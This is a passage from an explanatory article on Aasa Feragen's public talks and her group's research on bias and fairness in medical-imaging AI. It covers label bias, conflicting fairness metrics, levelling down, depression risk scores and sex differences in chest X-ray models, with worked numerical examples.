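# Aasa Feragen's public talks and stated views on trustworthy medical AI

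## Feragen's field, the public record and the fairness measures involved

Aasa Feragen is a professor at DTU Compute, the department of applied mathematics and computer science at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). She works on machine learning for medical images, which involves programs that learn from X-rays, brain scans or ultrasound images to detect disease or take measurements. Much of her research, and most of what she has said to a wider public since 2020, concerns how these programs fail. A model may work less well for one group of patients than for another, or give a confident answer without a basis for it.

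Feragen trained in pure mathematics at the University of Helsinki, where she took a master's degree in 2005 and a doctorate in 2010. Her doctorate was in topology, which studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. When DTU Compute (2023) announced her inaugural lecture as professor of medical image analysis, it listed geometry in machine learning and statistics, responsible machine learning, and biomedical imaging among her fields. She has continued to work on topology. The publication list on the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Aasa Feragen* page includes a paper on the topology of tubular networks in the pancreas and another on topological similarity in segmentation, which means outlining a structure, such as a tumour, in an image. The list also includes papers on gender bias in chest X-ray diagnosis and on shortcut learning, where a model relies on a telltale feature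 of the image that is unrelated to the disease.

The speaker biography in *Aasa Feragen*, on the events site of the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren, describes her emphasis as "understanding the ways in which AI can go wrong". This covers uncertainty quantification (estimating how far a model's output can be relied on), explainability (methods meant to show which inputs drove the output) and algorithmic fairness. Together these make up the responsible AI tools, the methods for checking or correcting AI. According to the biography, many of these tools are themselves AI systems, so they need testing too. *Aasa Feragen*, a profile on the TrustMind project website, also includes the tools' usability and reliability in her research focus.

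*Special Interest Group on Fairness of AI in Medical Imaging* (2024) lists Feragen as a board member of FAIMI, an academic group that runs workshops and free online symposia on the subject. FAIMI belongs to the network around MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, where Feragen was a programme chair in 2024. In December 2025 she was general co-chair of EurIPS in Copenhagen, a European counterpart to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, put attendance at about 2,200.

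Feragen's public statements are unevenly documented. On 2 May 2022 she spoke with Melanie Ganz and Sune Hannibal Holm, both of the University of Copenhagen, at an event of the Danish Society of Engineers (IDA). IDA's *Bias and fairness in AI* (2022) gives their joint abstract, and IDA also hosts a video of the same title. Her inaugural lecture of 27 January 2023 has an abstract. Her lecture of 6 June 2024 is documented by the organiser's blurb and programme in Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Creating Equitable Value with AI* (2024), and her half-hour talk of 5 November 2025 by the blurb in Digital Tech Summit's *From Lab to Clinic* (2025). The media record comes mostly from a list that DTU Compute keeps for the research project Bias and Fairness in Medicine. Feragen co-wrote two of the pieces with Ganz and Holm, one for the popular science site Forskerzonen in November 2020 and one for the newspaper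 Politiken in February 2023. She also discussed the project in the magazine Prosabladet, and in December 2022 she spoke on the radio station P3 about whether Google Translate is sexist. The list gives only a headline and a date for two further articles from 2020, in Politiken and Tech Management, so they are best treated as coverage of the project. Holm made the listed television appearances alone. Feragen's latest press quotation, in DTU Compute's *EurIPS 2025 an experiment with major impact but what comes next* (2025), is about European research meetings and does not concern medicine.

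### How a diagnostic model learns

Developers start with a collection of images, each labelled with a recorded answer such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", which often comes from a doctor's report or the patient's file. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. It turns an image into a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the patient has the condition. At first the scores are useless. The training program compares them with the labels, changes the values slightly to shrink the gap, and goes through the collection many times. Developers then test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training. To turn scores into yes-or-no answers, they pick a threshold, and the model flags every patient whose score is above it.

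The disease itself appears nowhere in this procedure. The model learns to predict the label, and if doctors tend to miss the disease in some group of patients, the model learns to miss it there as well. A little algebra makes this concrete. Suppose that doctors overlook a share *m* of the true cases in a group, at random, and never diagnose a healthy person. The chance that a patient with image *x* has a diagnosis on file is then

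P(diagnosis on file | *x*) = (1 − *m*) × P(disease | *x*)

and a well-trained model approximates the left-hand side. Now let doctors overlook 10% of cases in men and 30% in women (invented figures). A man and a woman who each have a true risk of 50% get scores of 45% and 35%, provided that the image gives away the patient's sex. With the threshold at 40%, the model flags the man and passes over the woman. Testing will not reveal the fault, because the test labels come from the same doctors: of every 100 such women, 35 really do have the diagnosis on file.

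This is label bias, meaning errors in the recorded answers that affect one group more than another. If the doctors had missed 20% of cases in both sexes, every score would have shrunk by the same factor, and the patients would still be ranked correctly by risk.

Feragen and her colleagues have stated the point in a milder and a stronger form. According to the abstract of the 2022 talk, in IDA's *Bias and fairness in AI*, algorithms that learn to replicate human decisions "also tend to replicate human biases". The stronger form, on DTU Compute's project page *Bias and fairness in medicine*, is that algorithms reproduce the biases in their training data "by their very nature". The milder form is easier to defend because, in the example, the gap between the man and the woman depends on the image carrying information about sex, and it would close if the developers took their labels from a more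 reliable source, such as a biopsy.

In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) trace bias to data collection and model training as well as to labels. A model can perform badly on a group that is rare in the data even when every label is correct, and a single overall figure will hide this. A set of FAIMI slides gives a simple case in which 90% of the test patients are white. The model's diagnostic accuracy is 95% overall, but 99% for the white patients and 68% for everyone else. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025), in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, tutorial notes for FAIMI, say that researchers have found such gaps in every area of medical image analysis. Most of the studies look at sex or race, some at age, and very few at anything else.

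### The measures, and a case where they conflict

The FAIMI slides define bias in AI as different levels of performance for different protected groups. That leaves open which performance, and there are several candidates:

- *Sensitivity*, or the true positive rate: of the patients who are sick, the share whom the model flags.
- *False positive rate*: of the patients who are healthy, the share whom the model flags anyway.
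- *Positive predictive value*: of the patients whom the model flags, the share who are sick.
- *Calibration*: agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If 100 patients get a score of 30%, about 30 of them should turn out to have the disease.

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's outputs or performance across groups, such as the difference in sensitivity between women and men. *Classification parity* requires a chosen performance measure to be equal across groups.

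A model that meets this requirement on one measure often cannot meet it on the others. In an illustrative example with two groups of 1,000 patients, 20% of group A and 5% of group B have the disease. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 50 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 950 |
| Sick and flagged | 160 | 40 |
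| Sick and missed | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 95 |
| All flagged | 240 | 135 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |

The model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups. Its positive predictive value is much lower in group B, where most of the alarms are false. Overall accuracy, the measure on the FAIMI slide, is slightly higher in group B because that group has so many healthy people whom the model correctly does not flag.

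The cause is the disease rate. Among flagged patients, the odds of being sick are

(sensitivity ÷ false positive rate) × (disease rate ÷ (1 − disease rate))

The first factor is 80 ÷ 10 = 8 in both groups. The second is 1/4 in group A and 1/19 in group B. So the odds are 2 to 1 in A and 8 to 19 in B, which gives the 67% and 30% in the table. If two groups have different disease rates, a model with equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates in both must have unequal positive predictive values, unless it raises no false alarms or, uselessly, finds no cases.

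Calibration has the same problem. Across the two groups combined, 200 of the 375 flagged patients (53%) are sick. A model that gave every flagged patient a 53% probability of being sick would be right on average, but its estimate would be too low for group A and far too high for group B.

There are two ways to equalise the positive predictive values. The first is to reduce the false alarms in group B from 95 to 20, a false positive rate of about 2%, while keeping sensitivity at 80%. Raising the threshold for group B removes false alarms but also removes some of the 40 correct ones, so reaching 20 without losing any of those requires a better model, which may not exist. The second way, which is always possible, is to add 300 false alarms in group A, which lowers its positive predictive value to 30% as well (160 of 540). This is known as levelling down, which means reaching equality by making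 results worse for the better-served group without helping the other.

Conflicts of this kind are common among fairness measures. In *Study of Fair ML Models from a Theoretical Perspective*, a seminar abstract from the University of Copenhagen, Bian calls the existing measures "usually incompatible with each other", so a model can pass some of them and still be unfair. In *Algorithmic fairness and ethical principles*, the abstract of an IDA lecture, Patscheider describes three principles for regulating bias that are each defensible but that no classifier can satisfy together. Patscheider connects them to choices such as who gets a donated organ.

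The arithmetic does not settle which measure should take priority. A sick patient has the same chance of detection in either group, and a healthy patient has the same chance of a false alarm, so the model in the example arguably wrongs nobody. But a doctor who takes an alarm to mean two-to-one odds of disease will greatly overestimate the risk for patients in group B. How much that matters depends on what follows the alarm. Doing 95 needless second scans may be acceptable to find 40 sick people, but doing 95 needless operations probably is not.

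The example also assumes equal sensitivity, but real groups may differ in task difficulty, meaning how hard the diagnosis is to make from the available data even with the best possible model. If a disease leaves fainter traces in one group's scans, there will be a gap in sensitivity however carefully the developers work. No one can tell from the gap alone whether better training could close it.

Label bias makes all of these figures harder to interpret, because every entry in the table depends on correct records of who was sick. Suppose the doctors had overlooked half the cases in group B. Then 100 patients are actually sick, and 50 of them are among the 950 recorded as healthy. The table would look the same whether the model catches most of these hidden cases or misses them. If it flags them as often as the recorded cases, 40 of its 95 "false alarms" are correct, and its real positive predictive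 value is 59%. If it has learned to overlook them as the doctors did, and flags them no more often than healthy people, it catches 5 of the 50, and its real sensitivity in group B is 45%.

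## 2020 to 2022: taking the problem of biased medical AI to the Danish public

In October 2019 the Independent Research Fund Denmark, a public funder, awarded Feragen 2,699,194 kroner for the project Bias and Fairness in Medicine. DTU Compute's *DFF grants ensure breadth and diversity in Danish research* (2019) lists it among six grants to the department for work on digital technologies. Feragen started the project on 1 April 2020 with Melanie Ganz, a computer scientist who works on brain imaging, and the philosopher Sune Holm. They planned to use large health registries to study bias in the diagnosis and treatment of major depression, then to "redefine fairness for the medical domain" and build models that meet the new definition.

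DTU Compute's project page compares medicine with hiring to show why medicine needs its own definition of fairness. In hiring, where discrimination is illegal, researchers treat fairness as a hard constraint, so the training program looks for the best model only among those that satisfy the fairness rule. Healthcare, according to the page, "is not constrained by the law, but by ethics". People would probably not accept worse diagnosis for one part of the population just because doctors cannot diagnose another part.

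This is too sweeping as a statement about law, since the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare. It works better as a point about what is being distributed. Only one applicant can get a given job, but diagnosing one patient correctly usually doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. A strict equality rule in medicine can therefore deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis without helping anyone else get one.

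The group went to the press early, and on 4 June 2020 Politiken ran an article headlined (in translation) "Algorithms copy doctors' prejudices about race and gender". The website of the Lab for Neuroimaging and Neuroinformatics at the University of Copenhagen lists it among Feragen's publications. Tech Management published "Algorithms can be sexist too" in November, and the group's own article, "Can artificial intelligence give fair predictions?", appeared in Forskerzonen on 29 November. The Prosabladet piece appeared in an IT union's magazine, and the P3 broadcast about Google Translate aired on 12 December 2022. The headlines, as DTU Compute lists them, show how the media framed the subject but not what Feragen argued.

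Most of the headlines are about prejudice and sexism. The group's academic paper from the same period gives a more complicated account, and one of its two main examples does not necessarily involve prejudice.

### Chest X-rays and depression

Ganz, Holm and Feragen wrote *Assessing Bias in Medical AI* (2021) for machine learning researchers at a workshop of the ICML conference. They considered how far a developer could realistically remove the bias in each of two cases from other people's research, and ran no new experiment.

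Case A comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a standard image-recognition network to detect 14 chest diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They varied the share of women in the training images (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), and the male and female sets held equal numbers of images for each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and tested every model separately on men and women. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

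Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. A model trained on equal numbers of images from each sex did about as well on each as a model trained on that sex alone, so balancing the data did not seem to reduce performance for either. The pattern held with two other network designs and a second X-ray collection. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that regulators should explicitly recommend gender balance and diversity in the data used for such systems.

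Ganz and colleagues were more interested in the gap that remained after balancing. For some diseases, such as pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), a model trained only on women was still better at diagnosing men, even though it was the best model for women and the worst for men. If a developer has already collected more images of women, it is not obvious what to try next.

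The paper's biological explanation is that breast tissue covers part of the chest in an X-ray and lowers the contrast of the organs behind it. This was a plausible guess in 2021, and Feragen and others tested it in 2023. The X-ray study could not show whether the explanation was right, partly because its labels came from a program that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If the program or the radiologists made more mistakes with women, the gap would be partly due to incorrect labels.

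Case B is depression, and here men are the group at risk. The paper cites Sandra Sigmon and colleagues (2005), who reported that men answered diagnostic questionnaires differently depending on whether they expected a diagnosis to lead to substantial treatment. Women showed no similar pattern. If men with depression avoid diagnosis, they end up in the training data labelled as healthy. The paper also cites Lisa Martin, Harold Neighbors and Derek Griffith (2013), who found that the measured rate of depression among men changes when the criteria include aggressive symptoms. The usual questions may simply be less informative about men. A model trained on existing diagnoses would then probably under-diagnose men, though the paper tests no such model. (The group built depression risk models later, in 2023.)

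Ganz and colleagues use the two cases to distinguish several sources of trouble, and a developer can do much more about some than others.

- *Imbalanced training data.* The remedy is to collect more examples from the missing group. If that is impossible, developers can adapt a model trained on other data, or create altered copies of the images they have, but both methods assume that patients vary in similar ways across groups.
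- *Different feature distributions.* The image or questionnaire carries less information about one group, as in the X-ray case. This is a difference in task difficulty, and balancing the data does not remove it.
- *Different levels of label noise.* This is label bias, as with men who avoid a diagnosis of depression.
- *No reliable standard to check against.* Unequal rates of diagnosis prove nothing by themselves, since women really do get breast cancer more often than men. Bias means unequal rates of error, and to count errors one has to know who was actually sick.

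The last problem makes the others hard to identify. If the criteria for depression are themselves skewed, a developer has to judge the model against some substitute for the true answer. The choice of substitute depends on what medicine is for, so the developer cannot make it just by looking at the data. The paper mentions diagnostic accuracy, length of life and perceived quality of life as candidates.

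### Levelling down

In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men have a disease, and a model detects it in 70 of the women and 90 of the men. The developers cannot improve detection in women, but a rule requires equal sensitivity. They can comply by raising the threshold for men until the model detects the disease in only 70 of them. This closes the gap, but the model now misses 20 more men and detects the disease in no additional women.

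The higher threshold also spares some healthy men a false alarm. But if that made it better for men overall, the developers should have adopted it already, whatever the figure for women.

This is the levelling-down objection to classification parity. Ganz and colleagues write that definitions based on parity "seem to require equality" even when the result is worse for one group and better for nobody, and that this "seems problematic in the medical context". Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who are not part of the Danish group, argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that developers level down without noticing because the software does this automatically.

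They explain this by how methods for enforcing fairness choose a model. Such a method typically looks for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality rule. Accuracy falls least when the method changes the results of patients whose predictions are uncertain, and both groups include such patients. So the method flags some of the uncertain cases among women, stops flagging some among men, and might settle at 80 each. Ten more women get a diagnosis, but ten men lose theirs. The men's loss does nothing for the women, since the developers could have changed the women's threshold alone. Raising the women's figure to 90 would mean flagging women with a fairly high predicted chance of being healthy, which would cause more false alarms. Reports on fairness often give only the gap between the groups, which is zero whether both are at 70, 80 or 90.

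Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The toolkits reached parity by improving the figures for one sex and worsening them for the other. These examples used income and credit data, and the paper's cancer-screening case is imaginary. The experiment therefore shows what the software tends to do, but not that any hospital has levelled down a diagnostic model.

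Mittelstadt and colleagues would also keep fairness metrics, which they call "a helpful warning" that a system may be harming groups in different ways, but they object to using them to choose which model to deploy. They would rather set a minimum level of performance for every group. In the example, a minimum sensitivity of 80% would require the developers to detect the condition in ten more women and accept the extra false alarms, without changing the results for men.

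None of this shows that the original gap of 70 to 90 is fair, and Ganz and colleagues also give the argument that it is unfair. The gap means that men get better treatment and longer, healthier lives. Even if women are harder to diagnose from an X-ray only through bad luck, and nobody has wronged them, people often accept a duty to compensate for natural disadvantages. On this view, society owes women better diagnostic tools, such as a different kind of scan.

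Even that may not produce equality, because the new method may help men as much or more. If it finds 75 of the women and 97 of the men, both groups are better off. But the gap has grown from 20 to 22, so someone judging the method by the gap alone would have to reject it.

Other writers on health ethics disagree about whether a gap with a biological cause is unjust. *The ideal of equal health revisited* (2009) accepts that levelling down is never good but holds that equality often is, which fits the Danish group's counter-argument well. By contrast, *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) argues that differences stemming from clinical or biological characteristics "are not unfair" and call for caution in using the model more than for correcting it. This second position is hard to apply because it requires deciding what counts as biological. Breast tissue is anatomy, but people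 decide whether to rely on an X-ray and which imaging methods to fund.

In the depression case the cause is at least partly social, and Ganz and colleagues ask whether that makes an ethical difference. Society can change its attitudes to depressed men but not anatomy, although the person training the model can change neither.

### What developers, doctors and society should do

In line with this division of labour, the paper recommends that developers report performance separately by characteristics such as gender, age and ethnicity. They should also train on one group and test on another, to see how stable the model would be in a clinic, and report as far as possible which features the model relied on. They should explain what a false positive and a false negative mean for the patient. They should treat the recorded diagnosis as a stand-in for the truth, choose it carefully, and assess how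 the choice affects the results.

The advice to users is harder to act on. They should consider whether an unequal algorithm is wrong on balance, taking into account the good it does, and whether it matters that a bias has a biological or a social origin. Those are questions for a hospital's management or an ethics committee, and a doctor with a patient waiting can do little with them. But Ganz and colleagues also observe that clinicians end up responsible for justifying decisions made with the algorithm's help. The one recommendation for society is to ask whether healthcare resources, including those spent on medical AI, are distributed fairly and reach the people who benefit most.

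Feragen, Ganz and others soon did the kind of study they had recommended to developers. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) varied the share of women in the data for detecting Alzheimer's disease from MRI brain scans. They compared a simple statistical formula with a neural network. The formula had four inputs: the patient's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of two brain regions, the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. The neural network had 337,000 adjustable values and received the whole three-dimensional scan.

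The researchers trained and tuned the models on sets of 379 people. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each set, and about 34% of the people in every set had Alzheimer's. The researchers then tested the models on balanced groups of 100 other people. In a harder test, the models had to predict which of 514 people with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems that fall short of dementia) would receive an Alzheimer's diagnosis within five years.

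The simple formula performed about the same whatever the mix of women and men in the training data, while the neural network tended to improve for both sexes as the share of women rose. The X-ray study would lead one to expect a model to do best on each sex when that sex dominates the training data. Only three of the neural network's eight trends were statistically significant, two for men and one for women, and all three came from the harder test, so the evidence is only suggestive. The simple formula also beat the neural network overall, and it did significantly better on women than on men. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports a gap in the same direction.

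Petersen and colleagues hypothesize that the disease may differ between the sexes. Brain damage may progress faster in women once doctors suspect the disease, which would explain why women's scans make clearer training examples. Women may also show stronger symptoms than men with the same amount of damage, and so get their diagnosis earlier. That is harder to reconcile with the results, because an earlier diagnosis should mean fainter signs in the scan. The researchers also warn that every image was prepared using standard templates built from scans in earlier study databases. Even the "all-male" training sets therefore contained some information about women, which may have hidden part of the effect.

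When the researchers split the patients by age instead of sex, they found the more familiar pattern. Training on a higher proportion of younger patients tended to improve results for younger patients and worsen them for older ones. So a balanced dataset is a sensible default, but it does not guarantee equal results, and the best mix may depend on the disease.

### The 2022 webinar and the exchange with other fields

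The IDA webinar of 2 May 2022, held for an audience of engineers, had a technical half followed by a philosophical one, according to IDA's announcement. The first half introduced AI at a high level, showed through examples how bias gets in, and discussed what algorithms can do to compensate. The second covered explainability, responsibility and bias. The announcement does not specify which of the three speakers took which half.

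The abstract's question about explainability is what kind of explanation matters for trust and patient-centred care, which is narrower than whether an engineer can trace a calculation. Its question about responsibility is whether opaque systems create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly answer for a harmful decision. The doctor may have been unable to check the model's output, and the developer never saw the patient. This is a problem for the 2021 paper, which left clinicians to justify decisions. The abstract doesn't give the speakers' answers to these questions.

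Meanwhile, Feragen, Ganz, Holm and Eike Petersen, also of DTU, ran a seminar series on responsible AI, open to anyone online. DTU Compute lists ten talks between May 2021 and June 2022. Timothy Miller of the University of Melbourne spoke about what explainable AI should learn from the social sciences, and Laure Wynants of Maastricht University spoke about the "disorderly world" of COVID-19 prediction models. In November 2021, Enzo Ferrante, a co-author of the X-ray study, presented the work on gender bias.

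Ferrante also opened *Responsible Machine Learning in Healthcare*, an invited workshop in Copenhagen on 27 and 28 October 2022. Petersen was the contact person, and the funders included the Independent Research Fund Denmark. Feragen is not among the twelve listed speakers. Their subjects included privacy and power imbalances in health data, regulation, testing AI with its users, and a Copenhagen hospital's experience with AI in routine work on Parkinson's disease.

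## 2023: limits of equal performance, and the call for engineers to join the debate

Feragen gave her inaugural lecture as professor on 27 January 2023. The abstract, which DTU Compute published with the invitation, addresses other engineers ("my technical colleague"). It opens with familiar AI failures: models that break down under new conditions or learn shortcuts, and "blatant racism and sexism". Social scientists, activists and politicians have taken up these problems. Feragen argues, for three reasons, that it "would be a mistake" for technical people to leave the discussion to them, though they find this easy to do because the discussion is largely ethical and political.

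Engineers can build tools that show how they work and where they fail. This would support a better-informed debate and, ideally, better-informed political decisions, which will affect how much good engineers can do with AI. Engineers who understand the complaints can also build technology that fits more easily into real-world practice, which makes their work more valuable. Responsible AI also offers "exciting, open technical challenges".

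The second and third reasons appeal mainly to engineers' own interests, which makes sense given the audience. Under the first, engineers supply information and others decide. The papers Feragen's group wrote that year imply a larger role for engineers, because developers make ethical choices whenever they pick a measure or rank patients.

Five days after the lecture, Politiken published an open letter by Feragen, Ganz and Holm, *Kære minister, forestil dig et fremtidsscenario, hvor du går ned med stress* ("Dear minister, imagine a future scenario in which you go down with stress", 2023). According to the one-sentence summary in DTU's research database, problems can arise if AI discriminates against certain population groups. The entry doesn't name the minister or give the letter's demands.

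### Ranking people by their risk of depression

The letter's scenario resembles a study that the group released the same month. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) trained a model to estimate a person's risk of major depression from demographic information. They imagined a health service using it to decide who gets scarce help first. From national registry data for 2000 to 2018, they drew two separate sets of about 240,000 people, one for training and one for tuning and testing. Half the people in each set had a diagnosis.

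The model had an AUC above 0.7 overall, but between 0.6 and 0.75 depending on the group. Chance is 0.5, so the scores carried little information in the worst group. *The blind use of AI in healthcare can lead to invisible discrimination*, an October 2023 news article from the University of Copenhagen, put the difference at "up to 15%", apparently referring to this gap of 0.15. It also says that the researchers trained the algorithm on the health data of six million Danes, but that is probably the size of the registry, since the training set was far smaller. The article quotes Ganz and Holm but not Feragen. Ganz warned that a municipality could distort access to treatment while acting "in good faith". Denmark was not using AI to help diagnose depression at the time.

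Petersen and colleagues argue that developers should judge a risk score before anyone decides what to do with it. They consider a score fair if it is about equally informative for every group, which requires similar calibration and a similar ability to separate the sick from the healthy. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every woman the average risk for women would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless.

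Even a score that passes both tests can produce a lopsided ranking. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have these risks, and the model estimates all of them correctly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk half | 500 people at 90% | 500 people at 60% |
| Lower-risk half | 500 people at 40% | 500 people at 10% |
| Number who are sick | 650 | 350 |

The AUC is 0.77 in both groups. If a clinic has 500 places and works down the list, every place goes to group A, although group B has 35% of the sick people. With 1,000 places, group B gets half, which is more than its share.

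The clinic could reserve 35% of the 500 places for group B. It would then reach about 398 sick people instead of 450, and some people with a 60% risk would get help before others with a 90% risk. Petersen and colleagues offer proportional places as one possible requirement, but they don't show that it justifies these drawbacks. They do show that a list adjusted this way no longer ranks people by risk, so they suggest that a system might report a risk and a suggested rank separately.

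In the depression data, people in hard-to-predict groups also tended to get scores near the middle, so fewer of them reached the top of the ranking. A group can therefore be disadvantaged just because the available data contain little information about its members.

### Small groups and calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort people into bins by predicted risk and compare the prediction in each bin with the share who turn out to be sick. Suppose that a model correctly gives everyone in a bin a risk of 30%. With *n* people in the bin, chance alone makes the observed share miss 30% by a typical distance of

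√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ *n*)

This is about 14 percentage points for 10 people and 1.4 points for 1,000. The usual metrics count a miss in either direction as an error, so the misses don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model will look worse in a minority group simply because the group is small.

Petersen and colleagues' remedy combines a correction for chance with a method for choosing the number of bins. In simulations it performed better than the existing metrics, though some distortion remained. They also recommend publishing an uncertainty range for each group. When they tried this with data on 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, with reoffending as the outcome, the ranges for small groups were so wide that they could hardly call the model fair or unfair.

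Chance affects other fairness metrics too. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) rechecks published gaps between racial groups in chest X-ray models. For the label "no finding", the false positive rate differed by 3 percentage points in one dataset and 8 in another. After an adjustment to the estimate of chance, only the 8-point gap remained statistically significant.

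A better metric can't correct biased labels, however. The researchers both trained and tested the depression model on doctors' diagnoses, so they could not detect the under-diagnosis of men that the group had suspected in 2021. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can miss any amount of unfairness if the data are biased.

### Why a model does worse for one group

The risk score paper leaves the causes of such gaps for another occasion. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, take them up. They argue that a model may fall short of what is achievable for a group, or the task itself may be harder for that group. They use a standard formula to separate the two. If developers trained the same kind of model many times, on different random samples of patients, its average error for a group would be

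expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

"Bias" here is a statistical term for how far the average prediction is from the best possible one. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to the next. Irreducible error is what remains even with unlimited data and an ideal model, because the image doesn't fully determine whether the patient is sick.

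Suppose half the patients in each of two groups are sick. In the first group, the images are clear enough for an ideal model to give each patient a risk of either 90% or 10%, which leaves an irreducible error of 0.09. In the second group, the images are blurred and allow only 70% or 30%, which leaves 0.21. Training on more blurred images could bring a model closer to 0.21 but never below it. To reduce the error further, developers would need sharper images or another kind of test.

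The paper's recommendations depend on the cause:

| Cause | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Too few patients from the group, with a very flexible model | More patients from the group, or a simpler model |
| A model too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| The same image means different things in different groups | Separate models, or extra information about the patient |
| Wrong or biased labels | More reliable labels, or a different outcome to predict |
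| A harder task | Additional or different measurements, or a redefined task |

In the 2020 X-ray experiments by Larrazabal and colleagues, networks did worse on the sex with fewer training images, even though they were flexible enough to learn a good rule for each sex and a network can tell the sexes apart from an X-ray. This happened because ordinary training minimises the average error, and the majority counts for most of that average.

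The formula also fits the group's Alzheimer's study, where adding women to the training data may have helped both sexes. Clearer training examples reduce variance, and they add no bias if the signs of disease are similar in men and women.

A task can be harder for some groups for physical reasons. Ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be of lower quality, and changing hormone levels can make some diagnoses harder in women if nobody measures those levels. But the paper also mentions patients who see a doctor at a different stage of disease or are scanned on different equipment, so a task can also be harder for a group because the health system serves that group badly.

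"Better data" can also mean better labels. The paper's main success story is a dermatology study by Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), who greatly reduced the performance gap between skin colours by training models further on images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. By contrast, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) analysed a commercial algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. It underestimated the needs of people with poor access to care because their costs were lower, and more data of the same kind would only have made it reproduce that error more precisely.

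Petersen and colleagues conclude that there is a path to equal performance "in most medical applications", by improving performance for the worse-served group rather than lowering it for others. This is more an aspiration than a finding, since they don't count applications and have few successes to point to. In practice, it is hard to work out which cause in the table applies. Developers can add patients from a group and see whether performance keeps improving, or use uncertainty quantification to tell whether the problem is too little data or too little information in the image. Both methods assume the labels are correct. In the plain-language summary of *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen (2023) describes finding the cause as the largest gap in the literature.

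### Testing the breast-tissue explanation

The paper appeared in July 2023. Its first example of a harder task was one that Feragen, Ganz and Holm had proposed in 2021: breast tissue obscures part of the lungs in women's X-rays. In August 2023, Feragen and Petersen were among the researchers who reported evidence against this explanation.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray …*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) used the NIH collection from the 2020 study and CheXpert, which has 190,299 frontal images. Some patients had more than 100 images, so the researchers kept one per patient, preferring an image labelled with the disease. They preferred these images partly because earlier work had found that a labelling program could turn a report of "no change from previous" into "no finding", even if the previous image showed disease. They trained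 networks on images that were 0%, 50% or 100% from women and tested them on equal numbers of women and men.

For pneumothorax, the networks did better on men in the NIH data, whatever the mix of men and women in the training set, but better on women in CheXpert. Breast tissue should have put women at a disadvantage in both datasets.

The researchers then cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of which collection the models were trained on. This suggests that something in the NIH images or labels caused the gaps.

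Weng and colleagues say they have "tentatively rejected" breast tissue as the explanation for the gaps, but their abstract makes the stronger claim that dataset-specific factors are "the main drivers". The tentative wording fits the evidence better, because in 2023 they had studied only two datasets and could not name the factors. Breast tissue may still matter in other datasets. Ferrante and Echeveste note that it makes the lower lungs harder to examine, even for radiologists.

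A likely factor is the models' reliance on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat pneumothorax, which *Slicing Through Bias* reported in 2024. The models were more likely to classify patients without a drain as healthy, including those who had the disease. If sick men in a dataset have drains more often than sick women, a model that relies on drains will seem better at diagnosing men. Once the researchers balanced drains between the sexes, the pneumothorax gap was no longer statistically significant. Relying on drains is an example of shortcut learning, and it also means the models work worst for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

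For a more recent model, *CLARiTy* (2025), AUC averaged over diseases differed by only 0.001 to 0.003 between the sexes on 25,595 NIH test images. But opposite gaps for different diseases can cancel out in such an average, so it doesn't show that the pneumothorax problem has gone away.

This supports the objection that "harder task" can become an excuse. A developer who accepts that women's X-rays are harder to read has a reason to stop looking for faults in the data or the model, and in this case there were probably faults to find. But the group had offered breast tissue only as a possible explanation, two of the four helped to test it, and they wrote in their July paper that no cause of a gap makes it "unsalvageable". The experiment also suggests a way to check the explanation. If anatomy is the main cause, the same sex should do worse across different X-ray collections, and a developer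 who blames anatomy should be able to show this.

### Models made blind to demographic traits

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray even when doctors can't. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue against trying to prevent discrimination by removing this ability. Their theoretical argument concerns the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image and then turns into a risk score.

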